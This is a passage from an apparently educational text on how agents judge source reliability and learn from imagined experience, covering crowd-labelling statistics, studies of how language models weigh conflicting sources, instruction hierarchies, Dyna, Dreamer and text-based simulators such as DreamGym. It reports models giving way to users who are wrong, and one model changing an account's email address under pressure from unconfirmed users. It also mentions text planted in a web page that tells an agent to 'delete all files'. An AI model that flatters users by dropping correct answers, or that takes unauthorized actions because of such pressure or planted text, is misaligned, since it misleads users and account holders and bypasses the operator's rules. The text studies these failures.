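The forager can't use any of these calculations until she knows how often the neighbour is right. She could compare the neighbour's past reports with the truth, but often nobody has recorded it. Dawid and Skene (1979) faced this problem with patient records. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers.

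A small case shows why this is possible. Three operators, A, B and C, each report whether several hundred valves are open. A and B agree on 74 per cent of the valves, A and C on 58 per cent, and B and C on 56 per cent. Suppose each operator has a fixed accuracy p and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two operators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree at the rate

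p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

If x = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for one that is always right, then twice the rate at which A and B agree, minus 1, equals x_A x_B. The products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Then x_A² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so x_A is 0.8 and A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 60 per cent for C.

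An agent that weighs sources by these figures can end up siding with the minority. If B and C say that a valve is open and A says it is closed, the odds that it is open are (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) / (0.9/0.1), or 2 to 3, so the agent should believe A.

The full method gives each source a table of error rates, since an operator may be good at recognising open valves but poor at recognising closed ones. It estimates the true answers from the reports and the current error tables, then re-estimates the tables from the reports and those answers, and repeats. Dawid and Skene describe this procedure as slow but sure. Both steps are set out in Toloka's documentation of *crowdkit*, a software library for combining crowd workers' labels.

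This calculation goes wrong when sources share an origin. Suppose A is right 90 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, as before, but C now copies B. B and C agree on every valve, and A agrees with each of them on 74 per cent. The calculation now puts the accuracy of B and C at 100 per cent and that of A at 74 per cent. It ranks the most accurate operator last because it counts copying as independent confirmation. An agent that learns from the web faces this problem constantly, since many pages may paraphrase one press release.

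Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Two independent sources will often give the same correct date, but they will rarely give the same wrong one if there are fifty plausible wrong dates. But the agent can use this clue only if it already knows some of the right answers.

### How people filter testimony

Humans can't run these calculations for every remark they hear, yet they learn most of what they know from others. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people guard against misinformation with a set of mental mechanisms called *epistemic vigilance*. They say this vigilance is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but only because each of them monitors the others a little and pays closer attention when somebody behaves oddly.

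Some philosophers and psychologists think instead that people believe by default and check only when something seems wrong. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about Hopi words, and then a signal marking each one as true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had accepted each statement first. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had a reason to care what "Monishna" meant. When other researchers used statements whose falsity mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice that a situation calls for checking if they weren't already monitoring for it.

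Children develop different parts of the ability to judge a source at different ages. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) report that three-year-olds already prefer information from a kind person to information from a malevolent one, but that children only understand at about four that what a liar says is false. An agent also needs separate estimates of a source's intentions and its accuracy.

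Sperber and colleagues also point out that people can understand a message without accepting it. This matters for machine learning because plain fine-tuning does not appear to separate understanding from acceptance.

### Learning whom to believe during training

A model can nevertheless learn from ordinary training which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They used Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. Each person had six questions, on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth.

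The researchers replaced the names with random aliases, so a training text might contain the question "What did xyz do?" and the answer "Queen". Other training texts, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that stood for its source. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. Because the tags were random, the model could not have associated either one with reliability before this training.

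Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw definitions and questions together and could learn which tag marked reliable definitions. In the second, it saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. All of these definitions were correct, including those with the unreliable tag, and the tag was the only hint about whether to believe a definition. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

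The model answered more of the questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag, which means it had internalised those definitions more. The result held over 20 runs, each with its own aliases, tags and division of people into groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning* because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

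The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model could predict both about equally well, but it used one kind more when it answered questions. This is similar to the difference between a person understanding a message and accepting it.

The gap shrank when the researchers made the tags less informative, and it vanished when each tag came with true definitions half the time. When the tags were right about 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true ones with the bad tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. An attacker who could publish under a trusted name would benefit from this.

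Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested the model more directly by asking "What is the name of xyz?" The gap between the two familiar tags was larger on this test, but definitions with a tag the model had never seen before did even better than those with the reliable tag. A Bayesian agent would rank an unknown source between a proven good one and a proven bad one. The researchers could not explain the new tag's advantage, though the reliable tag did better than the new one when they merged the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models treat text from sources of different quality differently, but weaker evidence that they keep anything like a reliability score.

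The mechanism is also uncertain. Each training text pushes the network's weights in some direction. After the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag pushed them in a direction closer to that of questions about the same person than definitions with the unreliable tag did, so learning the reliably tagged definitions also improved the answers. Smaller training batches strengthened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when all the data was in one batch. But overall performance also fell with large batches, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The researchers found the effect in a small network trained from scratch and in an image model, so it isn't specific to Pythia. However, all their datasets were artificial, so we can't infer from them how strongly a model trained on the real web distinguishes an encyclopedia from a rumour site.

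### How current models weigh sources

Models already prefer some types of source to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, building or event, each table attributed to an invented source, and measured how the attribution shifted the probability of each answer. Overall, the models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

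Repeating a claim overturned this ranking. When two tables from the same social media user contradicted one from a government agency, all 13 models moved towards the repeated claim, by 30 points on average. When the researchers instead listed two different users above a single table, the average shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government agency's claim. The models were responding to how often the text appeared rather than to how many sources supported it. Bayes' theorem implies the opposite pattern, since a second user may add evidence and a repeated table adds none.

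Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the repetition effect by up to 79 per cent and kept most of the original ranking. It also worked on types of source not included in the training. All the tests used short tables and made the models choose between answers, so the size of the effect may differ when a model can reason at length.

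Models that reason make another mistake. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, built workplace chats in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company would keep. In some versions, one source backed its claim with impossible statistics, for example a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. A real one would be more than 50 times wider. The researchers measured the source's influence as

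(model's estimate − consensus) / (source's figure − consensus)

which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the source. In one example the consensus was about 82 per cent, the source said 49, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52 to 55 after remarking that the interval looked suspicious. That is an influence of roughly 0.86.

Across six models, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones. When the researchers showed the models only the claim and asked for a statistical review, all six nearly always spotted the impossible interval. They were much worse at spotting some other flaws, so lack of ability explains part of the failure. But they didn't discount the source for the impossible interval, even though they could detect it.

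Prompts with instructions on what to check also made the models more sceptical of valid statistics, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. But their strongest prompt did make two models somewhat more selective. It lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39 and that of valid ones by 0.18. For GPT-5.4, the drops were 0.22 and 0.04. However, the prompt listed the exact flaws to look for, which a real user would rarely know.

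Scepticism and judgement are easy to confuse in tests that only count how often a model gives in. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore had simulated users dispute both right and wrong answers from seven models, using the same words in each case. They measured discrimination as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often the model gives way to a user who is right, F is how often it gives way to one who is wrong, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives way to 80 per cent of right users and 25 per cent of wrong ones scores about 1.5. One that gives way to everybody equally scores 0, however ready it is to accept corrections.

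GPT-6 Luna and its higher-reasoning version, Luna Pro, scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way to the user at least 96 per cent of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so its change of mind was almost no evidence of who was right. Citing a textbook without describing its contents made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little effect on most models and made the two GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

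Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if the reason for changing it held up when checked. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also cut how often Llama accepted correct users' answers from 99 to 38 per cent. The newest models are clearly better than the older ones at telling correct users from wrong ones, but an instruction to be careful mostly makes a model less likely to change its answer, whether the user is right or wrong.

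### Authority is a separate question

An agent also has to know whose commands to follow. Developers usually train language models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's or operator's system message takes priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages take priority over text that the agent finds in documents or web pages. If a web page contains the sentence "delete all files", the agent should treat it as part of the page's content, not as an order.

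This ranking doesn't establish whose reports are true. The operator of the pumping station may be entitled to order a pump start and still be wrong that the valve is closed. A pressure gauge's reading may be the best evidence available, even though the gauge can't give orders. In the first paper of *Trust in Agent Societies* (AAMAS, 2011), the proceedings of a workshop on trust between software agents, Adalı and others distinguish authority from trustworthiness. They describe authority as something that social norms assign to a source in addition to its trustworthiness, and give the example of a commander who counts as an authoritative source even when his trustworthiness is in doubt.

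Instructions often contain reports. "Close the red valve" implies that the valve is open, while "start the pump now that the valve is closed" states that it is closed. The agent can accept the operator's right to decide about the pump and still weigh the claim that the valve is closed like any other report. If the gauge indicates that the valve is open, the agent should tell the operator before starting the pump, since she probably wouldn't have given the order had she known.

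Current models seem better at following a ranking of sources than at weighing evidence. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had the seven models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Users without confirmation pressed them with claimed credentials, citations and repeated demands. Five of the models never made the change, including Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer under similar pressure. Ministral 3B changed the address in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

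The rule was easy to apply because the system message settled the matter. Most factual claims have no such message to settle them, and if an agent always believed the source at the top of the hierarchy about facts, anyone who took over that position could decide what the agent believes.

### Where trust can start

An old objection to this approach is that an agent must already know something to judge a source, and if it learned that from another source, it had to judge that source first. Philosophers whom Sperber and colleagues call reductionists hold that testimony gives knowledge only if the hearer's reasons for accepting it come from perception or inference. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, rejected this requirement and held that people are entitled to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge defends a modern version of Reid's view, in which we may accept what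 somebody presents as true unless we have stronger reasons not to.

Default trust suits a child among relatives better than an agent on the internet, where publishing a false statement takes almost no effort and strangers can control the channel. But reductionism looks hopeless for a model that has only ever read text, as the valve example shows. The agreement rates between the three operators fit accuracies of 90, 80 and 60 per cent, but they fit 10, 20 and 40 per cent equally well, because operators who are usually wrong agree with each other as often as operators who are usually right. Collecting more data on how often they agree would not show which set of accuracies is correct.

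Checking even one valve helps the agent tell whether A is right 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. If A was right about that valve, the result favours 90 per cent by nine to one, and three successful checks favour it by 729 to one. The agreement rates then determine the accuracy of B and C, whom the agent never checked. A small amount of real experience can thus help the agent judge a large amount of testimony.

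An agent can start with no opinion about a source. A standard rule estimates reliability as (correct reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2). Before any checks this gives 50 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent ignores the source. After 9 correct reports out of 10 it gives 83 per cent and a ratio of 5, and after 90 out of 100 it gives 89 per cent and a ratio of about 8. Young children also judge sources by their past accuracy. In two experiments described in an abstract on PhilArchive, most four-year-olds trusted the informant who had been accurate before, but ignored that informant when the report conflicted with what they had seen themselves.

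Spot checks therefore answer the objection, as long as the agent can observe something for itself. They also fit the evidence from language models. Basta and colleagues conclude that agents probably need ways to verify claims in order to discriminate better, because prompts alone helped so little.

But the agent must check reports like the ones it needs to rely on. A neighbour with a perfect record on bridges may know nothing about mushrooms. A dishonest source can answer every easily checked question truthfully and save its one lie for a question the agent can't check, so the agent should choose its checks at random and without warning. Some reports are too dangerous to test. The forager can walk to the bridge, but when the neighbour says a mushroom is safe to eat, she has to judge by the neighbour's record on mushrooms she could identify some other way.

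## How does an agent learn from experience it imagines?

The forager's neighbour can tell her which path to take, but she still has to practise before she can follow it without thinking. She can do some of this practice at her kitchen table by imagining the walk. *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) introduced Dyna, a way for machines to practise like this. A Dyna agent learns from each real step, uses it to improve its model of the world, and then learns from further steps that the model generates.

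### Dyna

In its simplest form, a Dyna agent keeps two tables. One holds Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The other is the model, which records the reward and the next state that followed each action. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Take an action a in the current state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Update Q(s, a) from this real step.
3. Record in the model that a in s led to r and s′.
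4. Do the following k times: pick a state and an action, look up the result in the model, and update Q as if the step had really happened.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same update, called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update removes.

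Suppose an agent walks down a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, followed by a goal. It can only walk forward, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In this example, α is 1, γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On the first real walk, the step from A brings no reward and leads to B, whose value is still 0, so A's value stays at 0, and B's does too for the same reason. The step from C reaches the goal, so C's value becomes 1.

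The agent now imagines the step from B. It looks up the step, finds that it leads to C, and sets B to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Then it looks up the step from A and sets A to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All three values are now correct after three real steps. If the agent had imagined the step from A before the step from B, A would have stayed at 0.

Without imagined steps, the agent needs a second walk to give B its value and a third to give A its value, for a total of nine real steps. In a corridor of 100 cells, it would need 100 walks, or 10,000 real steps. A Dyna agent needs one walk of 100 real steps, plus about 9,900 imagined steps if it picks them at random. The total number of updates is about the same, but 99 per cent of them require only computing time.

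In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a 6-by-9 grid maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. He compared agents that took 0, 10 and 100 imagined steps after each real one, averaging over 100 runs. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without imagination had learned only the last move before the goal, as in the corridor, while the agent with 100 imagined steps already had a policy for a large part of the maze. By its fourth trip, the agent with 100 imagined steps generally found and followed the shortest path.

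### When the maze changes

A model made from past steps becomes wrong when the world changes. Sutton let agents use a short path for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. The Q-learning agents reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. When they walked into the new barrier, the real result corrected the model, and imagined steps could then lower the values all along the old path.

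A new shortcut is harder to discover, because the old path still works and nothing the agent does contradicts its model. The forager will notice a fallen bridge when she reaches it, but she could miss a new bridge for years. When Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, only the agent with an exploration bonus found it. This agent added

ε√n

to the reward in each update, where n is the number of steps since it last tried that action in that state for real. With ε = 0.01, an action that the agent has not tried for 2,500 steps gains a bonus of 0.5, half the reward for reaching the goal. The bonus also applies to imagined steps, so the agent will plan a whole trip to a place it has not checked recently. Some of these trips are wasted, and before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus earned rewards at a slightly lower rate.

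### From tables to compact states

Dyna's tables work for a maze of 54 squares but not for an agent that sees through a camera, because even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers and the agent will almost never see the same image twice. Researchers therefore replaced the tables with neural networks. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) revived the idea by training agents entirely inside simulations that a network had generated, according to Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026).

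The best-known systems of this kind are the Dreamer family. They turn each image into a compact state and imagine the states without generating the images, a method researchers call *latent imagination*. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

An encoder turns the current image into a compact state z, made up of discrete codes. The world model also keeps a running memory h, which it updates from the previous memory, state and action:

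hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

A third network, the dynamics predictor, predicts zₜ from hₜ, without the new image. During training the image is available, so the encoder can compute the actual zₜ, and training brings the prediction closer to it. Other parts of the model learn to reconstruct the image from h and z, and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

The dynamics predictor gives probabilities for many possible next states rather than predicting just one. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, explains why this matters with a game in which an agent must evade three predators. If a predator may go left or right, a model that blends the two will predict a path down the middle, which the predator will never take. Wong's agents that used a blending model tended to freeze briefly when a predator changed its strategy.

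After training, the model can keep predicting without new images. It starts from a state the agent really visited, and a policy network called the *actor* chooses an action. The model predicts the next state and reward, the actor chooses again, and so on for 15 steps. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trains on each real step about 32 times and starts a 15-step imagined rollout each time, which makes about 480 imagined steps for every real one.

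A second network, the *critic*, estimates how much discounted reward will follow from each state if the actor continues as it does now. Both networks learn from the imagined rollouts. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely to choose those that lead to less. A small bonus for randomness stops the actor from settling on one action too early. In the real environment the actor picks actions directly, without looking ahead, so Dreamer is an example of background planning.

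### The λ-return

An imagined rollout stops after 15 steps, but the rewards that matter may come much later. Dreamer therefore trains on a mixture of the rewards in the rollout and the critic's estimates of what will follow. This mixture is called the λ-return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ [ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ], with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout

- rₜ is the reward that the model predicts for this step.
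- γ is the discount factor, which DreamerV3 sets to 0.997.
- cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, so nothing after the end counts.
- vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state. The Dreamer papers print it as vₜ, but the sum only works if it belongs to the next state.
- Rₜ₊₁ is the λ-return for the rest of the rollout.
- λ divides the weight between the rest of the rollout and the critic's estimate. DreamerV3 sets it to 0.95.

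If λ is 0, the agent uses the first predicted reward and relies on the critic to estimate the rest, much as in Q-learning. If λ is 1, it adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic only for the last state.

Suppose the agent imagines one full walk along the corridor with γ = 0.9, and the critic still gives every cell a value of 0. The return from C is 1, because the episode ends there. With λ = 0.95, the return from B is 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855, and the return from A is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.855, or about 0.73. A single rollout therefore gives A a return close to its correct value of 0.81, and the gap closes as the critic improves. With λ = 0, the return from A would be 0.

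Setting λ below 1 also limits the effect of bad predictions late in a rollout. With λ at 0.95, the return from the first step of a 15-step rollout puts a little under half its weight on the end of the rollout, even before discounting. The rest goes to the critic's estimates for earlier states, which depend on fewer of the model's predictions.

In Minecraft the agent acts 20 times a second, so 15 imagined steps cover only three quarters of a second, and the critic has to estimate the rewards that come later. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. With γ at 0.997, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3 per cent of its value, so a reward for the diamond alone would have almost no influence on how the agent plays at the start. An earlier competition had rewarded 12 items, from a log to the diamond itself. Hafner and colleagues kept this list but gave every item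 the same reward of 1 point.

### Diamonds from scratch

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a better one, find and smelt iron for a third, and then dig deep underground. Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. Earlier agents that got diamonds had learned from human play or from a specially designed sequence of lessons. DreamerV3 got them without either, using the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks.

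In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million real steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor. By the end of training, the agent earned an average of 9.1 points per episode. The best of three agents that learned without a world model earned 7.1, and none of the three found a diamond.

Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. It also had some help from the interface. It received a list of the items it was carrying and could craft an item with a single action. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down for long enough.

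They also found that DreamerV3 performed worse when they stopped the model's states from learning to reconstruct images than when they stopped those states from learning to predict rewards and values. Most of what the agent needed therefore came from learning how the world looks and changes, which doesn't depend on the task. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls this separation between knowledge of the world and the task an advantage of world models, since an agent given a new goal can keep what it knows about how the world works.

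### Diamonds from recorded play

DreamerV3 needed 1,400 hours of its own play, much of it bad. Bad play does no harm in a game, but a half-trained robot could break something. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained Dreamer 4 entirely from a fixed set of recordings, without letting it act in the game. The recordings were 2,541 hours of Minecraft that OpenAI had paid people to play, and they included the video, the mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of events such as crafting a tool.

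In the first of three training phases, the world model learned to predict video. It compresses each frame and generates the next one by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in four passes, where comparable models use 64, so it can run at the speed of the game on one graphics processor. Small mistakes accumulate when a model builds each frame on the last, so Hafner and colleagues had the network predict the clean frame directly instead of the more common target, the direction from noise to clean frame. This change cut a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video from 124 to 57.

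In the second phase, the model learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards on 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe. The rewards came from the event log. Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against over-optimistic predictions. They designed the network so that the current task could not directly affect its predictions of the future. Otherwise, it might have predicted iron whenever the task was to find iron. They also trained the video predictions in this phase only on random clips, leaving out the extra clips of successful play used for imitation.

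The third phase was practice in imagination. Each rollout began from a moment in the recordings and continued with the policy's own actions. Dreamer 4 uses the same λ-return as DreamerV3 but a different rule for the policy. Training minimises

L = ½ mean₋[ln π(a | s)] − ½ mean₊[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 mean[D(π ‖ π₀)]

π is the policy. mean₊ averages over the imagined steps whose return was at least as high as the critic predicted, and mean₋ averages over the others. Minimising L makes the actions in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. Only the sign of the difference counts, so a return of 0.31 where the critic predicted 0.30 has the same effect as a return of 1. This keeps tasks with large rewards from dominating training. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and π₀, a copy of the policy frozen before this phase. It keeps the policy close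 to human play, and therefore in situations similar to those the model was trained on.

The researchers then ran each agent through 1,000 one-hour episodes in the actual game. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4, after imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
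| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Gemma 3 is a general model from Google for images and text. The last two columns compare the same agent before and after the third phase, so the difference between them is the effect of imagined practice. Practice made no difference to easy items but raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. In successful episodes, it also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

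Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data. It did so in seven of 1,000 episodes. If imagined practice had no effect on diamonds, there would still be about a 1 in 128 chance that all seven successes went to Dreamer 4 and none to the comparison agent without that practice. The result for iron pickaxes is much stronger evidence that the practice worked, because Dreamer 4 succeeded 290 times and the comparison agent 169 times.

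However, the larger improvement came before imagined practice, when the agent used representations that the world model had learned by predicting video. The agent that imitated players using these representations made an iron pickaxe 16.3 percentage points more often than the one that imitated them from scratch, and imagined practice added another 12.1 points. Some of the first gain may come from extra data, because the world model trained on the full set of recordings, including parts that the simpler agent never used.

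Dreamer 4 also didn't have to work out the order of the tasks, because during the test it followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. DreamerV3 had to discover the order itself and had half as long per episode, but it could craft with a single action. Dreamer 4 had to work from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Dreamer 4's 0.7 per cent is therefore not comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4 per cent.

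### Video models as places to train

Dreamer 4's world model is a video generator that responds to actions. Several companies have built similar models for people to explore, and an agent could in principle train in any of them. But the model has to predict the effects of actions correctly, not just produce realistic video, because the agent learns from those effects. If placing three blocks makes a finished wall appear, the agent will learn that three blocks are enough to build a wall.

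Hafner and colleagues tested world models of Minecraft by having a person play inside them with a mouse and keyboard, as in the real game. The player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, 5 in the larger version of Oasis, a model from the companies Decart and Etched, and none in Lucid-v1. Oasis often generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. The researchers chose the tasks themselves and the sample is small, but the test measures whether a model responds correctly to a player's actions, which image quality doesn't show.

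Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a much wider variety of scenes, but Hafner and colleagues couldn't include it because it accepts only camera movements and a single general "interact" button. Minecraft needs a full set of controls, including actions for crafting, which an agent couldn't practise in Genie 3.

Training environments of this kind would be easier to build if the models could learn from ordinary video, which doesn't record people's actions. Dreamer 4's results are encouraging. When the researchers gave the model all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only 100 of them, it got 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, as judged by one measure of image accuracy, and 100 per cent by another. In a separate test, they gave it actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It still got about three quarters of the benefit in the game's two other dimensions, which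 look very different and which it had seen only in video without actions.

These two experiments measured how closely the generated frames matched real ones, not how well an agent trained on them would play. A model could score well on the whole image and still get one small item wrong. In Dreamer 4's full model, for example, items in the player's inventory sometimes change without reason. The model also uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so if the agent walks away from a chest and comes back 20 seconds later, the model has no record of the chest.

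### Remembering the maze

Short memory is a general problem for world models. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) studies it in mazes where the agent sees only a small area around itself and has to return to coloured targets it passed earlier. In one of its examples, DreamerV3's model went back to its starting point and predicted surroundings that didn't match what had been there before.

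Their solution is to keep training during the test. At the start of each new maze, the agent copies its networks, and after every step it trains the copy on what it has seen in this maze, mixed half and half with older experience so that it doesn't forget. The policy then trains in the updated model. The agent effectively stores the layout of the maze in its weights.

In the largest two-dimensional maze, the method raised DreamerV3's average score from 46 to 185. R2I, a newer model designed for long memory, improved from 172 to 244, above the human average of 201, which comes from only ten episodes. The method changed little in the smallest maze, where the agents already did well. The predictions also became more accurate, so much of DreamerV3's difficulty must have come from the model its policy trained in.

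The improvement requires more computation during the test. The agent also needs to receive rewards during the test, because the model keeps learning to predict them. A household robot could use the method to learn the layout of a new kitchen, but only if something there signaled when it had succeeded.

### What stays real

However much an agent imagines, some of its training and testing still depends on the world outside the model.

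| System | Data behind the world model | Source of the rewards | Test outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | The agent's own steps | The maze | The same maze, while learning continued |
| DreamerV3 | About 1,400 hours of the agent's own play | The game | New game worlds, while learning continued |
| Dreamer 4 in Minecraft | 2,541 hours of human play | Events logged during human play | 1,000 episodes in the game |
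| Dreamer 4's robot model | 180 hours of robot video with actions | None | None |
| Burchi and colleagues' agents | The agent's own steps, including those in the test maze | The mazes | New mazes, while learning continued |

Imagined practice would save the most in robotics, but the robot model in the table is only a simulator so far. Hafner and colleagues trained it on recordings that included successes and failures. People could then steer an imagined robot to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel, and the physics looked right. But the researchers did not train a policy in this model or run one on a physical robot, so we don't know whether skills learned in the model would work on a real robot. Zidan and colleagues cite DayDreamer, which applied the Dreamer method to physical robots, as an example of world models in use. But they count the transfer from simulation to reality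 among the field's persistent problems.

The timing of real data matters as well as the amount. Dyna and DreamerV3 alternate between acting and imagining. If the model wrongly predicts that a cliff is safe, the agent will soon walk off it, and the fall becomes training data that helps correct the model. Dreamer 4 has no such correction, so a mistake in its model can shape the policy throughout the third phase, and nobody will see the effect until the agent plays the real game.

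The rewards and the critic's values inside a rollout are also predictions. This mattered greatly in Wong's experiments with the predator game, where agents alternated between 1,000 real steps and 20,000 imagined ones. The standard agent scored about −9, where 0 is perfect. A version that imagined several branches at each step and kept those with the highest ratings, which came mainly from the critic, scored −54. Wong's explanation is that the critic gave high values to unrealistic rollouts early in training, so the agent selected those rollouts to learn from, and they contained no real observations to correct the critic.

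## Can a language model stand in for the real environment?

The forager could also practise with a friend who has never visited her wood but has read a lot about woods. She says she is taking the left fork, and he describes what she finds there. A language model can do the same for an agent that works through text, for example by shopping online, editing files or searching the web. The model reads the task, what has happened so far and the agent's latest action. It then writes what the agent would see next, such as a web page or an error message, and sometimes a reward.

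In symbols, the simulator f predicts

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀ … oₜ, a₀ … aₜ)

where c describes the task and the setting, o₀ to oₜ are the observations so far, and a₀ to aₜ are the agent's actions. Dreamer's world model makes the same kind of prediction, but it starts out knowing nothing. A language model has already read about thousands of shops, programs and error messages, so it should need fewer records of the environment it has to imitate.

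The Tongyi DeepResearch report, which describes a web-research agent from Alibaba, sorts training environments by what the agent gets back when it acts. In a prior-knowledge environment, it gets nothing back and has to work from what it already knows. A simulated environment returns imitated results, and a real one returns actual results. Each is slower and more expensive to practice in than the one before, but gives the agent more new information.

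### DreamGym

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta built a simulator called DreamGym. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on recorded interactions with three environments. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million products, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text, and WebArena has working copies of sites such as forums and shops. In this work, "real" training means training in these environments, not on live websites.

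DreamGym's simulator writes a short list of the things on a web page that matter, rather than the code of the whole page. In one example, the agent has to find the message that Jack attached to his first code change of April 2023. The simulator generates a project page, and the agent clicks on the total number of changes. In a reasoning step, the simulator predicts that this click will open a list sorted by date, and then it writes the list. When the agent picks the entry for 2 April, the simulator writes a page with Jack's name, the time and the message "Add API migration notes".

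Three things help the simulator write a plausible page:

- It reads the whole history, so that the third page agrees with the first.
- It looks up similar steps in a *replay buffer*, a store of past interactions. An encoder turns each step into a vector, and the simulator retrieves those whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the current one.
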